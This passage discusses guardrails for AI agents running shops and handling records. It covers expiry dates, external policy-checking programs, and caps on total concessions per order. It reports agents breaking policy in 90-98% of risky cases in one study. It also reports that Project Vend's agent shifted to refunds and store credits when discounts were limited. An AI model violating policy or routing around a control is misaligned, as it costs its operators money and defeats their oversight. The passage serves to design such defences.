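Expiry dates limit how long an outdated record can stay in use. If a supplier's price changes at a random point in a 90-day period and nobody notices, the old price stays in use for an average of 45 days before the review. A shorter period reduces this delay but requires more reviews from the owner. The tool also has to block expired records, because an agent may use an expired price even if it can read the date.

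The most direct evidence is for checks that run outside the model. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested five models on email and file-sharing tasks where the relevant facts weren't visible to the agent. The models were told to get things done without unnecessary questions, and they broke the policy in 90% to 98% of the risky cases. A separate program with access to the missing facts judged the cases with 93% accuracy. In a shop, a program like this could detect that a customer had already received a refund by another route. Panavas and colleagues likewise recommend enforcing hard limits in software that can block an agent's tool calls.

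In Project Vend, Anthropic could have enforced Claudius's decision by removing its ability to issue discount codes. But when discounts fell in the second phase, refunds and store credits rose, so limiting one kind of concession may only lead the agent to give the money away in another form. A limit on total concessions per order, including discounts, refunds, credits and free items, would be harder to get around.
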